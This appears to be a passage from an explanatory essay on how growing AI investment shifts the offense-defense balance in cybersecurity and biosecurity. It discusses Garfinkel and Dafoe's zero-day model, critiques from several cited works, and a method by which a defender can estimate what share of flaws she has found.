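| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides have few resources, growth in those resources helps the attacker because he can exploit more of the gaps. As growth continues, the attacker runs out of places to strike because the defender has filled most of the gaps. An attacker who invests twice as much as the defender has five zero-days at the middle of the table instead of 2.5, but he too has none once she has found all ten flaws.

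Garfinkel and Dafoe name four conditions that together produce this pattern. Full coverage of a route must stop attacks on it, and a defender who invests enough must be able to cover every route fully. At some lower level of investment, the attacker must be able to exploit a gap. Finally, the overall attack must fail if it fails on every route, and achieve something if it succeeds on at least one. Security games for patrols usually have these properties. In the four-target example, four patrol units would stop every attack, but the defender has only one.

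Missile defence probably lacks the second property, because only so many interceptors can fly around a ship without getting in each other's way. If every interceptor has a 90 percent chance of stopping its target, an average of one missile gets through when each side fires ten, and ten get through when each side fires 100. AI monitoring would scale the same way if it always missed a tenth of attacks, however many agents the defender ran. Searching for software flaws is more promising, because a fix protects every copy of the program.

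Garfinkel and Dafoe add that different automated tools may find the same flaws as each other more often than different human experts do, which would help the defender. They consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous but expect it to favour defence in the long run, but only if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. AI tools that write more software could make that condition harder to meet.

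*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that the argument assumes companies will invest in defence. In the zero-day model, an attacker who invests five units against a defender who invests nothing can use all five flaws he finds. A software company with a large security team may get past the turning point while a small town's water utility never reaches it. The objection is serious for a society-wide defence because an attacker who compares targets will choose the utility. It also suggests that free tools and automatic updates for the weakest organizations may do more good than further improvements at the strongest.

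The argument may also fail outside computing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable AI system for predicting proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. In such a case, investing more doesn't ensure that the defender can stop an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. It also warns that tools built for defence can speed up attacks, since attackers can also use software that finds flaws.

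Some critics doubt that a technology favours either attack or defence. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that a technology's effect depends mostly on strategy and politics, and that even defensive weapons such as anti-missile systems can be destabilizing. It makes a partial exception for AI and biotechnology, where it considers some investment in defence very promising. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use the term "balance" for many things, including the extent of damage and the incentive to attack. It argues that deciding which side is ahead is of little use, because the goal either way is to shift the balance towards defence.

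History gives some reason for optimism. Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that the balance between offense and defense rarely changes, because deaths in conflict show no clear long-term trend despite enormous changes in weapons. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* finds this less reassuring, because deaths in conflict don't measure the balance and graphing them on a logarithmic scale hides large swings. Wars also depend on whether governments want to fight, so a stable death rate is weak evidence of how well a power grid could withstand attacks by thousands of AI agents.

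How a society reaches a stronger defence may also matter. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because they then have to arm heavily and any wars are large. The model covers states, not companies and hackers, but if its results applied here, a society could become worse off for a while even if defence eventually gained a large advantage.

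A defender could use the zero-day model to estimate which side of the turning point she is on, though Garfinkel and Dafoe don't propose this. Suppose her tools find 60 flaws and an independent team finds 50, of which 30 are also on her list. She has found 60 percent of the team's flaws, so she has probably found about 60 percent of all flaws. That would put her past the halfway point, beyond which further growth on both sides helps her. The estimate works only if the two searches are independent. If both used similar AI models and had 45 flaws in common, she would calculate that she had found 90 percent, even if many flaws remained that neither model could detect.
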